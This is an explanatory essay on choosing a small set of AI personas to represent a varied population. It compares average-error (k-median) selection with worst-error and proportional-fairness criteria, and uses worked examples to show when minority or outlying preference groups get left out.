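# Does choosing AI personas by average error neglect minority preference groups?

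## What does it mean to represent a population with a few personas?

Persona selection means choosing a small number of AI personas to represent a large population with different preferences. A persona is a model, a prompt or a simulated person with fixed preferences. A chatbot company might offer six personalities to all its users. A research firm might survey thirty simulated voters instead of ten thousand real ones. The usual rule is to choose the set that minimizes the average distance between each person and their nearest persona. That average can be small even when a minority of people are far from every persona, so it matters who those people are and whether another rule would serve them better.

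Representing a population with a few personas is a problem in pluralistic alignment, a branch of AI alignment research which holds that AI systems should reflect disagreement among people. Most language models learn what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a single reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how this method handles disagreement among annotators. Under idealised conditions, the standard fitting method ranks answers by how often a random annotator would prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which is the Borda count of voting theory. An answer that nearly everyone finds tolerable can then beat one that many people love and others reject. A set of personas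 could avoid this because different personas can answer the same question differently.

Researchers distinguish three forms of pluralism, following *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. Under steerable pluralism, it answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as priority for people with limited mobility. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as the population does, say 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time.

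### Why so few?

Giving each person their own persona would make selection unnecessary, but it would be expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company retires old models because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A model that is not already in memory also takes time to load, so offering many models can slow answers. There is also little data about any one person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested a separate reward model for each user, and this performed poorly because each model could not use information from other users with similar tastes.

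*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the argument from cost valid but overstated, because adapters (small add-on modules) can customise one shared model for each user with little overhead. The paper concedes that memory bandwidth and new users without a history remain difficulties. Its point about computing seems right and weakens the case for a short menu of personas, but adapters do much less to reduce the work of checking each persona. Every persona needs testing for safety and for odd habits, and human review and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) can be expensive for each one, as Kim, Moondra and colleagues point out in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026).

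A fault in one persona can also spread to the others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent goblin metaphors to a ChatGPT personality named "Nerdy", which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Training had rewarded creature metaphors only under the Nerdy setting, yet they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. A harmful habit could presumably spread the same way.

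### Menus, panels and slates

A persona set can serve as a menu, from which each user gets one persona. OpenAI offers a default ChatGPT style and six alternatives (professional, friendly, candid, quirky, efficient and cynical), and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. These presets change the tone of the answers but not the safety rules, so they cover little of what people disagree about. Kim and colleagues build a menu of models that differ more deeply, each striking a different balance between goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In one of their experiments, five models covered a grid of 14,911 possible balances to within a chosen tolerance, which suggests that a short menu can serve a wide range of preferences. Users don't have to choose from the menu themselves. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a chatbot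 shows answers from two personas in its catalogue and learns from the user's pick. How well a menu serves a user depends only on the persona that suits that user best.

A panel of personas stands in for people in a survey or product test. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a typical procedure in which researchers derive personas from behavioural data, give each one to a language-model agent, have the agents predict survey answers, and combine the predictions within each demographic group. This practice is common but has a poor record. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two models against more than 70,000 answers Americans gave to the World Values Survey. Persona prompts brought no clear overall improvement and disproportionately distorted the answers of some underrepresented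 subgroups. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center study, found that "digital twins" of respondents estimate the public mood badly, with especially large errors for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

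These are mostly failures of simulation, in which the persona does not answer as the people it represents would. Better selection cannot fully repair them. Conversely, even a perfect simulator fails a group if nobody chose a persona for it. A panel can also match the population's overall share while being wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani show this with a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and a model reverses the two figures. The overall share is 50 per cent either way.

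A slate is a short list of viewpoints that every reader sees, or that a model merges into one answer. Each viewpoint serves as a persona. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) reports a slate of five statements on abortion, each meant to represent 20 per cent of the US population. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which models of particular communities supply perspectives and a summary model merges them.

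Readers' attention limits a slate more than computing does, so *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) caps a slate's total length in words. The paper also gives an example in which nine people hold an opinion and one person holds the opposite. A slate with two statements of equal length would give all ten something to agree with, but would badly mislead a reader about the balance of opinion. The same two options on a menu would mislead nobody. Menus therefore fit most naturally with steerable pluralism, panels with distributional pluralism and slates with Overton pluralism, though a slate that allots space by popularity also has a distributional aim.

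### Preferences as points

To measure how close a persona is to a person, a developer has to give both a position. *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2025), which selects AI agents by average error, does this in several ways. For school pupils, each maths question becomes 1 if the pupil got it right and 0 if not, and the distance between two pupils is the number of questions on which their results differ. For a political survey, each answer becomes a number between −1 and 1, so 40 answers make a point with 40 coordinates. For written descriptions of paintings, a language model converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. Kim and colleagues instead use reward weights, so someone who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness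 is at (0.75, 0.25).

A person's representation error is the distance between their preferences and those of the nearest chosen persona. Suppose a survey has two questions, and the only persona is at (0.4, 0.3). Amira's answers put her at (0.8, 0.6). She differs from the persona by 0.4 on one question and 0.3 on the other, so her error is the straight-line distance, √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. Ben's answers put him at (−0.8, −0.2). He differs by 1.2 and 0.5, so his error is √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3.

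A distance d, in the mathematical sense, is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

Amira and Ben are about 1.79 apart. By the triangle inequality, any persona's distances to the two of them must add up to at least 1.79, so every persona is at least 0.89 from one of them. Their disagreement therefore sets a minimum error for any single persona, however well it is designed. Many of the guarantees for selection algorithms rest on this inequality.

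The distances may not reflect real differences in behaviour. Kim and colleagues asked models with different weights on two rewards, "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?" The model with equal weights gave nearly the same answer as a model with all its weight on one reward, while weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 produced a distinct answer, so evenly spaced weights did not give evenly spaced behaviour. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) warns that embeddings tend to group personas by wording and style, so clustering can average away minority preferences that the wording does not reveal.

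### Three ways to score a set

The developer starts from a candidate pool, meaning all the personas available for selection, and chooses k of them. Call the chosen set C and the number of people n, and write e(i) for the representation error of person i:

e(i) = the smallest value of d(i, c) over all personas c in C

The average error is the mean representation error over the population, and minimising it is the k-median problem:

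average error = (e(1) + e(2) + … + e(n)) / n

The worst error is the largest representation error of any person, and minimising it is the k-center problem:

worst error = max(e(1), e(2), …, e(n))

Proportional fairness, in its basic form, requires that no group of at least n/k people (a blocking coalition) could all get closer to one and the same unchosen persona than to any chosen one:

for every unchosen c, the number of people i with d(i, c) < e(i) is less than n/k

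With Amira and Ben, these criteria diverge even though there is only one persona. If the persona is exactly at Amira's position, her error is 0 and Ben's is 1.79. If it is halfway between them, both errors are 0.89. The average error is 0.89 either way, so minimising it gives no reason to prefer the midpoint, even though the worst error is half as large there. Proportional fairness also permits both choices, because with k = 1 a coalition has to include everyone, and moving the persona from either position can't bring it closer to both people.

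Trying every set is impractical with realistic numbers. A pool of 1,000 candidates contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that their version of the average-error problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Practical algorithms instead have an approximation factor, which limits how many times larger their average error can be than the lowest achievable. If the lowest achievable average error is 0.2, an algorithm with a factor of 3 never returns a set with an average error above 0.6. The factor limits the total error but not how the extra error is distributed among people.

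### Small groups and outlying groups

A preference group consists of people with similar preferences, whether or not they share a demographic label. Such a group can be small, with few members, or outlying, with preferences far from other people's. The word "minority" is often used for both, but the three criteria distinguish between them.

Suppose ten personas are chosen to represent 1,000 people. Fifty people with identical preferences are at a distance of 2 from the nearest chosen persona, and another 200 with identical preferences are at a distance of 0.5 from theirs. For each group, the pool contains an unchosen persona that would fit it perfectly. Under average error, the two groups have equal priority because each contributes 100 to the total error (50 × 2 and 200 × 0.5), or 0.1 to the population's average. Under worst error, the group of fifty has priority because it is farther from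 its nearest persona, and this would be true even if it had only one member. Under proportional fairness, a group needs at least 100 people (1,000 / 10) to object, so the 200 can object and the fifty cannot, however far away they are. A small group whose preferences are close to those of a larger group seldom needs protection under any of these rules, because a persona chosen for the larger group will suit it fairly well.

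## How are personas chosen by average error?

To choose personas by average error, a developer needs a pool of candidates and a way to search it. In Nguyen and colleagues' pool, each candidate is a language model whose prompt contains a few demonstrations, which are questions paired with real people's recorded answers. The model then answers new questions in the manner of those examples. The full pool contains every possible combination of demonstrations. For example, 50 pupils who each answer 20 maths questions provide 1,000 demonstrations, enough for about 166 million different prompts with three demonstrations each.

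Nguyen and colleagues call the average error of a chosen set C its representation gap, g(C). Instead of minimising it directly, they maximise the gain, f(C), which is the reduction in average error compared with having no personas at all:

f(C) = D − g(C)

D is a constant larger than any possible distance between a person and a persona, and it is everyone's error when the set is empty. The set with the largest gain also has the smallest average error, so maximizing gain instead of minimizing error doesn't change which set is best, though it greatly affects what an imperfect algorithm can guarantee.

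### The greedy step

A greedy algorithm starts with no personas and adds whichever candidate raises the gain most. It repeats this step until it has k personas, and it never removes one.

This works tolerably well because the gain is submodular, which means that a candidate adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set containing the small one. If every persona in A is also in B, then for any candidate c outside B:

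f(A + c) − f(A) ≥ f(B + c) − f(B)

Suppose a person's nearest persona is at a distance of 5 in A and 3 in the larger set B. A candidate at a distance of 2 from her reduces her error by 3 if it joins A, but only by 1 if it joins B. Adding personas to a set never increases her distance to the nearest one, so a candidate never reduces her error by more in the larger set than in the smaller one. The same holds for everyone, and therefore for the average.

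Because the gain is submodular, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of f(opt), the best gain that any k personas can achieve. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this in 1978. At any stage, adding all k personas from the best set would bring the gain up to at least f(opt), so at least one of them must be able to close 1/k of the remaining shortfall by itself. The greedy algorithm adds the best candidate available, so it closes at least that much. After k steps, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times f(opt), and (1 − 1/k)^k is below 1/e, or about 0.37, for every k.

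### One candidate per person

Even the greedy algorithm must examine every candidate at every step, and 166 million prompts are too many because a language model must answer a set of questions under each. Nguyen and colleagues try several shortcuts. One searches a random sample of the pool. Another builds each prompt one demonstration at a time, which works well in practice but has no guarantee. A third, the human-mapped variant, makes one candidate per person from that person's answers alone and runs the greedy algorithm on these n candidates. Its simple version picks each person's demonstrations at random, and a more careful version picks the ones that bring the candidate closest to the person.

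The human-mapped variant has a guarantee with two penalties in it:

f(greedy) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · (γ · f(opt) − ρ)

Here f(opt) is the best gain from the full pool. The coverage ratio γ compares it with the best gain possible if real people could serve as personas. The imitation error ρ is an upper limit on the distance between any person and the candidate made from that person's answers. If D is 100, f(opt) is 98, γ is 0.95 and ρ is 5, the guaranteed gain is 0.632 × (93.1 − 5), or about 56. Because ρ has to cover everyone, one person whom the model imitates badly can weaken the bound for the whole set.

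Restricting the choice to real people at most doubles the average error of the best set from any pool, before counting imitation error. If each persona in that set is replaced with the nearest of the people it serves, someone at a distance d from the old persona is at most 2d from the replacement, by the triangle inequality. Imitation error adds to this.

### A bound on the gain is not a bound on the error

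The figure of 63 per cent sounds more reassuring than it is. Suppose the maximum distance is 100 and the best possible average error is 2. The best gain is then 98, and the greedy algorithm must achieve at least 62 of it, which permits an average error of about 38. Rearranging the guarantee gives the general limit:

g(greedy) ≤ (1 − 1/e) · g(opt) + D/e

Even when some set of personas would fit everyone perfectly, the guarantee allows an average error of up to 37 per cent of D. D is also partly arbitrary, since doubling it leaves every greedy choice the same but makes the limit on the error much weaker.

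Greedy selection can do badly. For example, there might be 100 people at position 0 on a line, 100 at position 10 and one at position 5, with a candidate at each position and room for two personas. Alone, the middle candidate gives a total error of 1,000 and either end candidate gives 1,005, so the algorithm picks the middle first. It then adds one end, which leaves the 100 people at the other end 5 away from the nearest persona, for a total error of 500. The best set is the two ends, with a total error of 5. With D set at 11, the greedy set achieves 78 per cent of the best possible gain, well above its guarantee, but its error is 100 times the lowest possible. Adding more people at both ends increases this ratio without limit, so the greedy algorithm has no approximation factor for average error.

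Swapping the middle persona for the one at the unused end fixes this example. Local search makes such swaps until none lowers the error. If it can swap several personas at once, it has a factor of 3 + ε, where ε is a margin that the developer can make as small as they want with more computing. That was the best known factor for about a decade. *A (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithm for Metric k-Median* (Cohen-Addad, Grandoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work lowered it to 2.733, then 2.675, then 2.613, and presents an algorithm with a factor of 2 + ε.

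Most of these later algorithms replace the limit of k personas with a penalty for each persona. Raising the penalty reduces the number of personas, so the algorithm searches for a penalty that yields k. Often none exists, because a tiny change in the penalty takes the number from below k to above it. Earlier methods combined the sets with too few and too many personas, which multiplied the error by a further factor. Cohen-Addad and colleagues made the algorithm less sensitive to the penalty, so that it can move gradually from one set to the other and stop with only slightly more than k personas. They use a separate algorithm for cases in which removing even one persona would greatly increase the error.

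Several teams got the approximation factor below 2 in October 2026. *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I* (Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) reached 1.95 by changing how much each person "bids" towards selecting a nearby persona. *Iterative Randomized Rounding for k-Median in General and Euclidean Metrics* (Byrka, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reached 1.9999 by first solving an easier problem that allows fractions of a persona, such as half of one and half of another, and then converting the fractions into whole personas.

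An internal OpenAI model proved the best result, a factor of 1 + 2/e + ε, or about 1.736, as part of a release of mathematics described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Jain, Mahdian and Saberi had shown in 2002 that doing better than 1 + 2/e is NP-hard, so for general distances the question is now settled up to ε. *Metric Facility Location at the Approximation Threshold* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdian and Mirrokni, November 2026) gives a separate proof of the inequality behind the OpenAI result and uses it for a related problem in which each chosen candidate adds its own fixed amount to the total being minimized.

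The achievable guarantee depends on how distance is measured. If people's positions are points and distance is measured in a straight line, as in Nguyen and colleagues' political survey, Byrka and colleagues achieve a factor of 1.71955, slightly below the general barrier. If distance is instead a score, such as a language model's rating of how well a persona suits someone, it may violate the triangle inequality. No efficient algorithm can then guarantee any finite factor unless P = NP, even with somewhat more than k personas, as *An improved approximation algorithm for k-Median* (2025) explains. The greedy guarantee still holds, because submodularity does not depend on the triangle inequality.

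In the example with a best error of 2, a factor of 1.74 guarantees an average error of at most about 3.5, while the greedy guarantee allows up to 38. Few developers will need the newest algorithms for this, because with a few hundred people and candidates, greedy selection followed by exchanges is easy to run, and an exact solver will often find the best set.

### How well does it work?

Nguyen and colleagues test their methods on three populations. EEDI, a collection of pupils' answers to maths questions, supplies 50 pupils and 40 questions. OpinionQA, which draws on Pew Research Center surveys, supplies 500 Americans and 77 political questions. For WikiArt, a collection of paintings, they lacked data on individual annotators, so they simulated 100 people by giving a language model different personality profiles and having it describe 20 paintings. For each population, they chose personas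 using about half of the tasks and measured the error on the rest.

With Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, the careful human-mapped version had significantly lower error than greedy selection from a sampled pool on all three datasets. But on OpinionQA, with three demonstrations per prompt, it took an average of 197 minutes to choose each persona, compared with about three minutes for the simple version.

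They repeated the EEDI test on six other models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters (B in the table). Each set had ten personas with three demonstrations each. An error of 0.30 means that on 30 per cent of the test questions, or six out of 20, either the pupil or the nearest persona answers correctly and the other does not.

| Method | Phi-4-mini (4B) | Phi-4 (14B) | Qwen-3 (14B) | Gemma-3 (27B) | Qwen-3 (32B) | Llama-3.1 (70B) |
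|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random persona, run ten times | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ten random personas | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| One persona per cluster of pupils | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Greedy, sampled pool | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Greedy, one demonstration at a time | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
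| Human-mapped, simple | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Human-mapped, careful | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

For every model, one of the three new methods (the last three rows) has the lowest error, but it beats greedy selection from a sampled pool by at most 0.06, or about one question in 20. On the two largest models, both human-mapped versions do slightly worse than greedy selection.

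Many of the errors in the table are also higher than chance would produce. Ten personas that got each question right or wrong at random would have an expected error of about 0.33, because over 20 questions one of the ten will usually resemble a given pupil by luck. Language models prompted in different ways still tend to make the same mistakes, and a set of similar personas loses the benefit of ten tries. A good score therefore partly reflects how varied the personas are, rather than how faithfully each one imitates a pupil. There is some separate evidence of fidelity. On new questions, three selected personas had strengths and weaknesses across maths topics that resembled those of the pupils they matched most closely.

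Every error that Nguyen and colleagues report, including in the appendices, is an average over the whole population. They give no error by subgroup and none for the worst-served person. An average of 0.30 could mean that all 50 pupils have errors of about 0.30, or that 45 of them average 0.28 and the other five average 0.48. Errors by subgroup would be easy to add, at least for OpinionQA, where the data include each person's party, ideology and region. Nguyen and colleagues use these labels to describe the people whom particular personas represent, but not to compare how well the personas represent different groups.

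### A rule for electing committees

John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed electing committees by total misrepresentation in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions* (1983). Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate's misrepresentation of a voter is the number of candidates that voter ranks higher, so a first choice scores 0, a second choice 1, and so on. Each voter's representative is the committee member they rank highest, and the winning committee is the one with the smallest total misrepresentation. With distances in place of ranks, this is the k-median problem.

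Chamberlin and Courant added a second step, which persona selection usually omits. They weighted each committee member's vote by the number of voters that member represents. Suppose three members represent 60, 30 and 10 voters. With equal votes, the second and third could outvote the first, although they represent only 40 of the 100 voters. Weighting prevents this, so a committee chosen for variety can also make representative decisions.

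The same distinction applies to personas. A panel that estimates public opinion needs weights, since ten personas chosen for coverage will seldom represent equal shares of the population. Weights would also help with the slate of two opposing statements, one held by nine people and the other by one person, because a reader could see the balance. They make no difference on a menu, since each user gets one persona regardless of its weight. They also don't help a group with no persona close to its views, because the group's votes go to the persona that fits it least badly and may count towards positions the group opposes.

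### Two related systems

Some systems that look like persona selection minimise something else. *Prompts to Proxies* describes one that needs no data about individuals, only the published results of a survey. It first generates a varied pool of simulated respondents by giving a language model different attributes, such as ideologies or cognitive biases, and favouring the kinds of attribute that produce diverse answers. It then gives each respondent a weight, so that the weighted answers match the population's. The weights minimise:

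the sum, over all questions and answer options, of (true share − weighted share)² + a penalty on the total size of the weights

The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a small panel of personas. Another term keeps the weighted shares for each question adding up to about one. Across 14 waves of a Pew survey panel, the mean squared error on unseen questions was 0.014, at a cost of about 80 US cents per survey. If this measures error in the share choosing an option, the typical error is about 12 percentage points.

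This objective has no term for representation error, so it can be zero even when the personas match no real person. Suppose half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. Two equally weighted personas, one answering yes then no and the other no then yes, reproduce both shares exactly, yet each disagrees with every real person on one question. Squaring the error also gives small groups very little influence. If 5 per cent of people choose an option that nobody else chooses, and the panel leaves them out, the error on that option is 0.05, which becomes 0.0025 when squared. Under average error, the same group would count in proportion to its size. These properties are not flaws if the aim is to predict survey totals, but they make the method unsuitable for choosing a menu.

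The other system, PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering), is much closer to k-median. It was designed for devices such as powered exoskeletons, where regulation makes it expensive to validate a separate control policy for every user (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*). A version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*, treats this as a form of pluralistic alignment. Users label short recordings of movement as good or bad. PREC then trains a fixed number of reward models, each of which predicts the labels of one cluster of users, and trains one policy on each model.

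PREC alternates between two training steps. It first assigns each user to the reward model that best fits that user's labels, taking into account a preset weight for each cluster. It then retrains each model to minimise the total prediction loss on its users' labels, which grows when the model confidently predicts the wrong label. PREC measures misfit by prediction loss instead of distance and creates its representatives instead of picking them from a pool, but it still aims to minimise a total over all users.

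When a cluster's model is retrained, users outside the cluster also get a small weight, to stop the model from overfitting if the cluster is small. This "leak" could pull a minority's model towards the majority. With 30 users and a leak of 0.1, the 27 people outside a cluster of three would have a combined weight of 2.7, nearly as much as its members. In the experiments, however, the leak helped the users who were worst off. For Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the mean score of the worst-off 30 per cent was 0.481 with the leak and 0.364 without it. The improvements were smaller for the other three robots.

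Nguyen and colleagues do not report that score for the worst-off. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested PREC on 30 scripted users per robot. Each user's preferences were weights on three features, such as stability and energy efficiency, and each policy was scored from 0 to 1 by the user's own weights. For Walker2d, the average over all users was 0.577, not far above the 0.481 of the worst-off. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the average was 0.468, but the worst-off 30 per cent had only 0.165. Some of that difference may come from preferences that no policy for Ant could satisfy well, and this cannot be distinguished from neglect using the scores alone.

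## When does average error leave a group out?

A group can have a high error because no candidate persona in the pool suits it, or because the set with the lowest average error omits a persona that does. A developer can work out in advance when the second case will happen.

### Size times distance saved

Suppose a developer has settled on all but one of the k personas. Adding a candidate c saves each person the difference between their current error and their distance from c, or nothing if c is no closer than the persona they already have:

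saving from c = the sum, over all people i, of max(0, e(i) − d(i, c))

If c attracts only one group, whose members all have the same preferences, the saving is the size of the group times the distance that each member saves. The last persona therefore goes to that group when:

group size × distance saved > the largest saving from any other candidate

The greedy algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues makes this comparison at every step. The rule also applies to the set with the lowest average error. If that set has no persona for the group, each of its personas must reduce error at least as much as the group's persona would in its place, because otherwise swapping the two would lower the average.

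Example A has 1,000 people whose preferences lie on a line, with 450 at position 0, 450 at 10 and 100 at 30. The developer can choose two personas from a pool that has one at each of these positions. Personas at 0 and 10 leave the 100 people at 30 a distance of 20 from the nearest persona, for a total error of 2,000 and an average of 2. Replacing either one with the persona at 30 would match those 100 people exactly but leave 450 others 10 away, for a total of 4,500. Choosing the lowest average error therefore selects the personas at 0 and 10.

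The small group would get a persona if it were more than 45 from position 10, where the nearest large group sits. Leaving out its 100 members produces a total error of 100 times that distance, while giving them a persona produces a total error of 4,500. At a distance of 44 they would still go without, although they would be more than four times as far from the nearest large group as the two large groups are from each other. At the original distance of 20, the small group would need more than 225 members, or just over a fifth of the population, to get a persona. Adding a compromise persona at 5 to the pool would change none of this, because it would leave 900 people 5 away, which also totals 4,500.

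The group left without a persona need not be a minority. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied what 1,649 Americans want from AI systems. Participants judged ten scenarios, each setting two of five values against each other. In one, a user with few savings asks for help with an immediate resignation letter, and the AI can either write it or first talk through the user's finances. The researchers used the answers to give each person a weight for every value. A person's margin is the difference between their two highest weights, which measures how much they prefer their favourite value to their second favourite.

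| Favourite value | Share of people | Mean margin | Share × margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 0.079 | 0.026 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 0.113 | 0.026 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0.154 | 0.030 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0.078 | 0.014 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 0.203 | 0.015 |

Safety has the most supporters, but many of them like another value nearly as much. Autonomy has the highest product, with far fewer supporters than safety. Equity has a slightly higher product than helpfulness, with less than half as many supporters. The products are only a rough guide, because a small menu may lack someone's second choice as well as their first.

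Mitic and colleagues recommend a menu of two systems, one devoted to honesty and one to autonomy. They measure each person's regret, which is how much worse the best system on the menu is for that person than one devoted to their favourite value. The mean regret is 0.074 for this menu, about half the 0.140 for the 23 existing models they audited, even though neither system on the menu is designed for the largest group.

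### Distant individuals

Example B has twelve people and three personas. Five people are at position 0, five are at 1, one is at −1000 and one is at 1000. The pool again has a persona at each occupied position. Average error is lowest when the two outliers each get a persona and the other ten people share one. If the shared persona is at 0, the five people at 1 each have an error of 1, for a total of 5. Giving each group of five its own persona would leave one outlier without one, and the total error would be at least 999. Minimising average error therefore leaves a group with 42 per cent of the population without its own persona, while two individuals get one each.

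This choice is defensible if the distances measure harm accurately, since one person's loss of 999 is much greater than five people's combined loss of 5. But it makes the number of personas available to ordinary users depend on how extreme a few people are. A loner who is more than 5 away from the nearest persona takes priority over five people who are each 1 away from theirs. Someone could therefore gain a persona by exaggerating their answers.

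The scale on which preferences are recorded limits how many people one person can outweigh. In Nguyen and colleagues' maths data, two pupils' results can differ on at most 20 questions. One pupil's error can therefore fall by at most 20, which outweighs at most 19 pupils whose errors would each fall by one. Preferences recorded as continuous numbers have no such limit, because the difference between two large groups can be arbitrarily small.

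Minimising average error can assign personas to scattered groups in the same way as it does to loners. In *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019) describe a city that will build three parks for three groups of equal size. Two groups live in compact neighbourhoods near each other, and the third is spread across a distant suburb. Minimising average distance puts two parks in the suburb and leaves the two neighbourhoods to share one. Suppose each group has 100 people. If a second suburban park reduces the distance for suburban residents by an average of 20, it reduces the total distance by 2,000. If the neighbourhoods are 10 apart, giving each its own park reduces the total by only 1,000. Chen and colleagues use a more extreme case, much like Example B, to prove that proportional fairness and low average error can conflict without limit.

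A large group far from everyone else may also have to share a compromise persona that suits almost none of its members. *Approximate Group Fairness for Clustering* (2022) considers k groups so far apart that each gets exactly one persona. With 100 people and five personas, one group could have 20 members at position 0, one at 1 and 20 at 2. Placing the persona for these 41 people at 1 gives the lowest total error, 40, compared with 41 at 0 or 2. That persona fits one person exactly but is a distance of 1 from the other 40, even though they make up two fifths of the population and the remaining 59 people have four personas.

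Giving a small group more than its share of personas can matter even if everyone has a persona that fits. *Low Cost, Fair, and Representative Committees in a Metric Space* (Jerrett and Anshelevich, 2025) describes a case with most of the population at 0 and a few people at slightly different positions near 1. Suppose 96 of 100 people are at 0 and the other four are at 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. With five personas, minimising average error gives one to the 96 and one to each of the four, so everyone's error is zero. Nobody has reason to complain if each person picks a persona from a menu, but if the personas form a panel with equal votes, 4 per cent of the population controls 80 per cent of the votes.

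Jerrett and Anshelevich treat this as a separate problem from under-representation. They propose that any ℓ representatives should have more than (ℓ − 1) × n/k people near them, where "near" means within the greatest distance between any two of those representatives. The four personas around 1 fail this test because they need more than 60 people nearby and have only four. Example B passes because its personas are so far apart that everyone counts as near. The test therefore detects representatives crowded around a few people, but not single personas given to isolated individuals.

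Choosing personas by average error can therefore neglect a small group at a moderate distance. It can also assign personas to distant outliers, leaving fewer for large groups. Giving more weight to distance would help the 100 people in Example A, but it would also make the loners in Example B more likely to get personas.

### Squaring the distances

The popular clustering method k-means gives more weight to distance by minimising the sum of squared errors:

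k-means total = e(1)² + e(2)² + … + e(n)²

With squared error, the loner in Example B outweighs five people who are each 1 away once the loner's distance exceeds about 2.24, instead of 5 with unsquared error. *Robust Trimmed k-means* (2021) shows the same pattern in a data set where standard k-means places a centre on an outlier and merges two real clusters. *Sparse K-spatial-median clustering for high-dimensional data* (2026) attributes this sensitivity to squaring, which amplifies large deviations so that a few extreme observations can dominate the result.

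Squaring the errors helps the 100 people in Example A. The total squared error is 100 × 20² = 40,000 if they are left out and 450 × 10² = 45,000 if they get a persona. They are still left out, but by a small margin, and they would get a persona at any distance above about 21.2, compared with 45 without squaring. Most versions of k-means also allow a centre anywhere, not only at positions in a pool. A persona at position 5 could then serve both large groups with a total squared error of 900 × 5² = 22,500. The best set that makes the 100 people share a persona has a total of about 32,700, so they would get their own at the original distance of 20.

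Using unsquared distances reduces the influence of outliers but does not remove it. Statisticians measure robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can make a result arbitrarily wrong. *A fast and recursive algorithm for clustering large datasets with k-medians* (2011) notes that k-median has no positive breakdown point, since a single point, if far enough away, can pull a centre to itself. This is a worst case, and in the paper's simulations k-median remained competitive with more robust methods when outliers were few and only moderately far away.

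### Discarding outliers

Another option is to ignore the most distant people. In k-median with outliers, a version that *Linear Programming based Approximation to Individually Fair k-Clustering with Outliers* (2024) traces to Moses Charikar, the developer sets a number z and may discard up to that many people. *Approximation Schemes for Clustering with Outliers* (2017) defines the task as choosing both a set C of k centres and a set Z of at most z discarded points to minimise:

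the sum of e(i) over all people i outside Z

For any set of personas, discarding the people with the largest errors lowers the total error most. With z = 2 in Example B, the developer discards the two loners and gives each group of five its own persona, with one persona left over. The total error falls to zero because it no longer includes the loners, who are about 1,000 away.

In Example A, discarding makes neglect worse. If z is 50, or 5 per cent of the population, omitting the group adds 50 times its distance to the total error, because half of its members no longer count. Giving it a persona adds 4,000, because the developer can instead discard 50 of the 450 people who are 10 away. The group must now be more than 80 from the nearest majority point to get a persona, compared with 45 before. If z is 100, the developer can discard the whole group, so it gets no persona however far away it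 is.

Deleting an entire group is a known danger in statistics. In *A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis*, García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues (2008) show a data set with three clusters, the most scattered of which contains 10 per cent of the points. An analyst who asks for two clusters and discards 10 per cent of the points loses the scattered cluster, but would find it by asking for three and discarding nothing. They add that it is not obvious whether a small, tight group of outliers is a genuine group or contamination, and that this depends on the analyst's model of the data.

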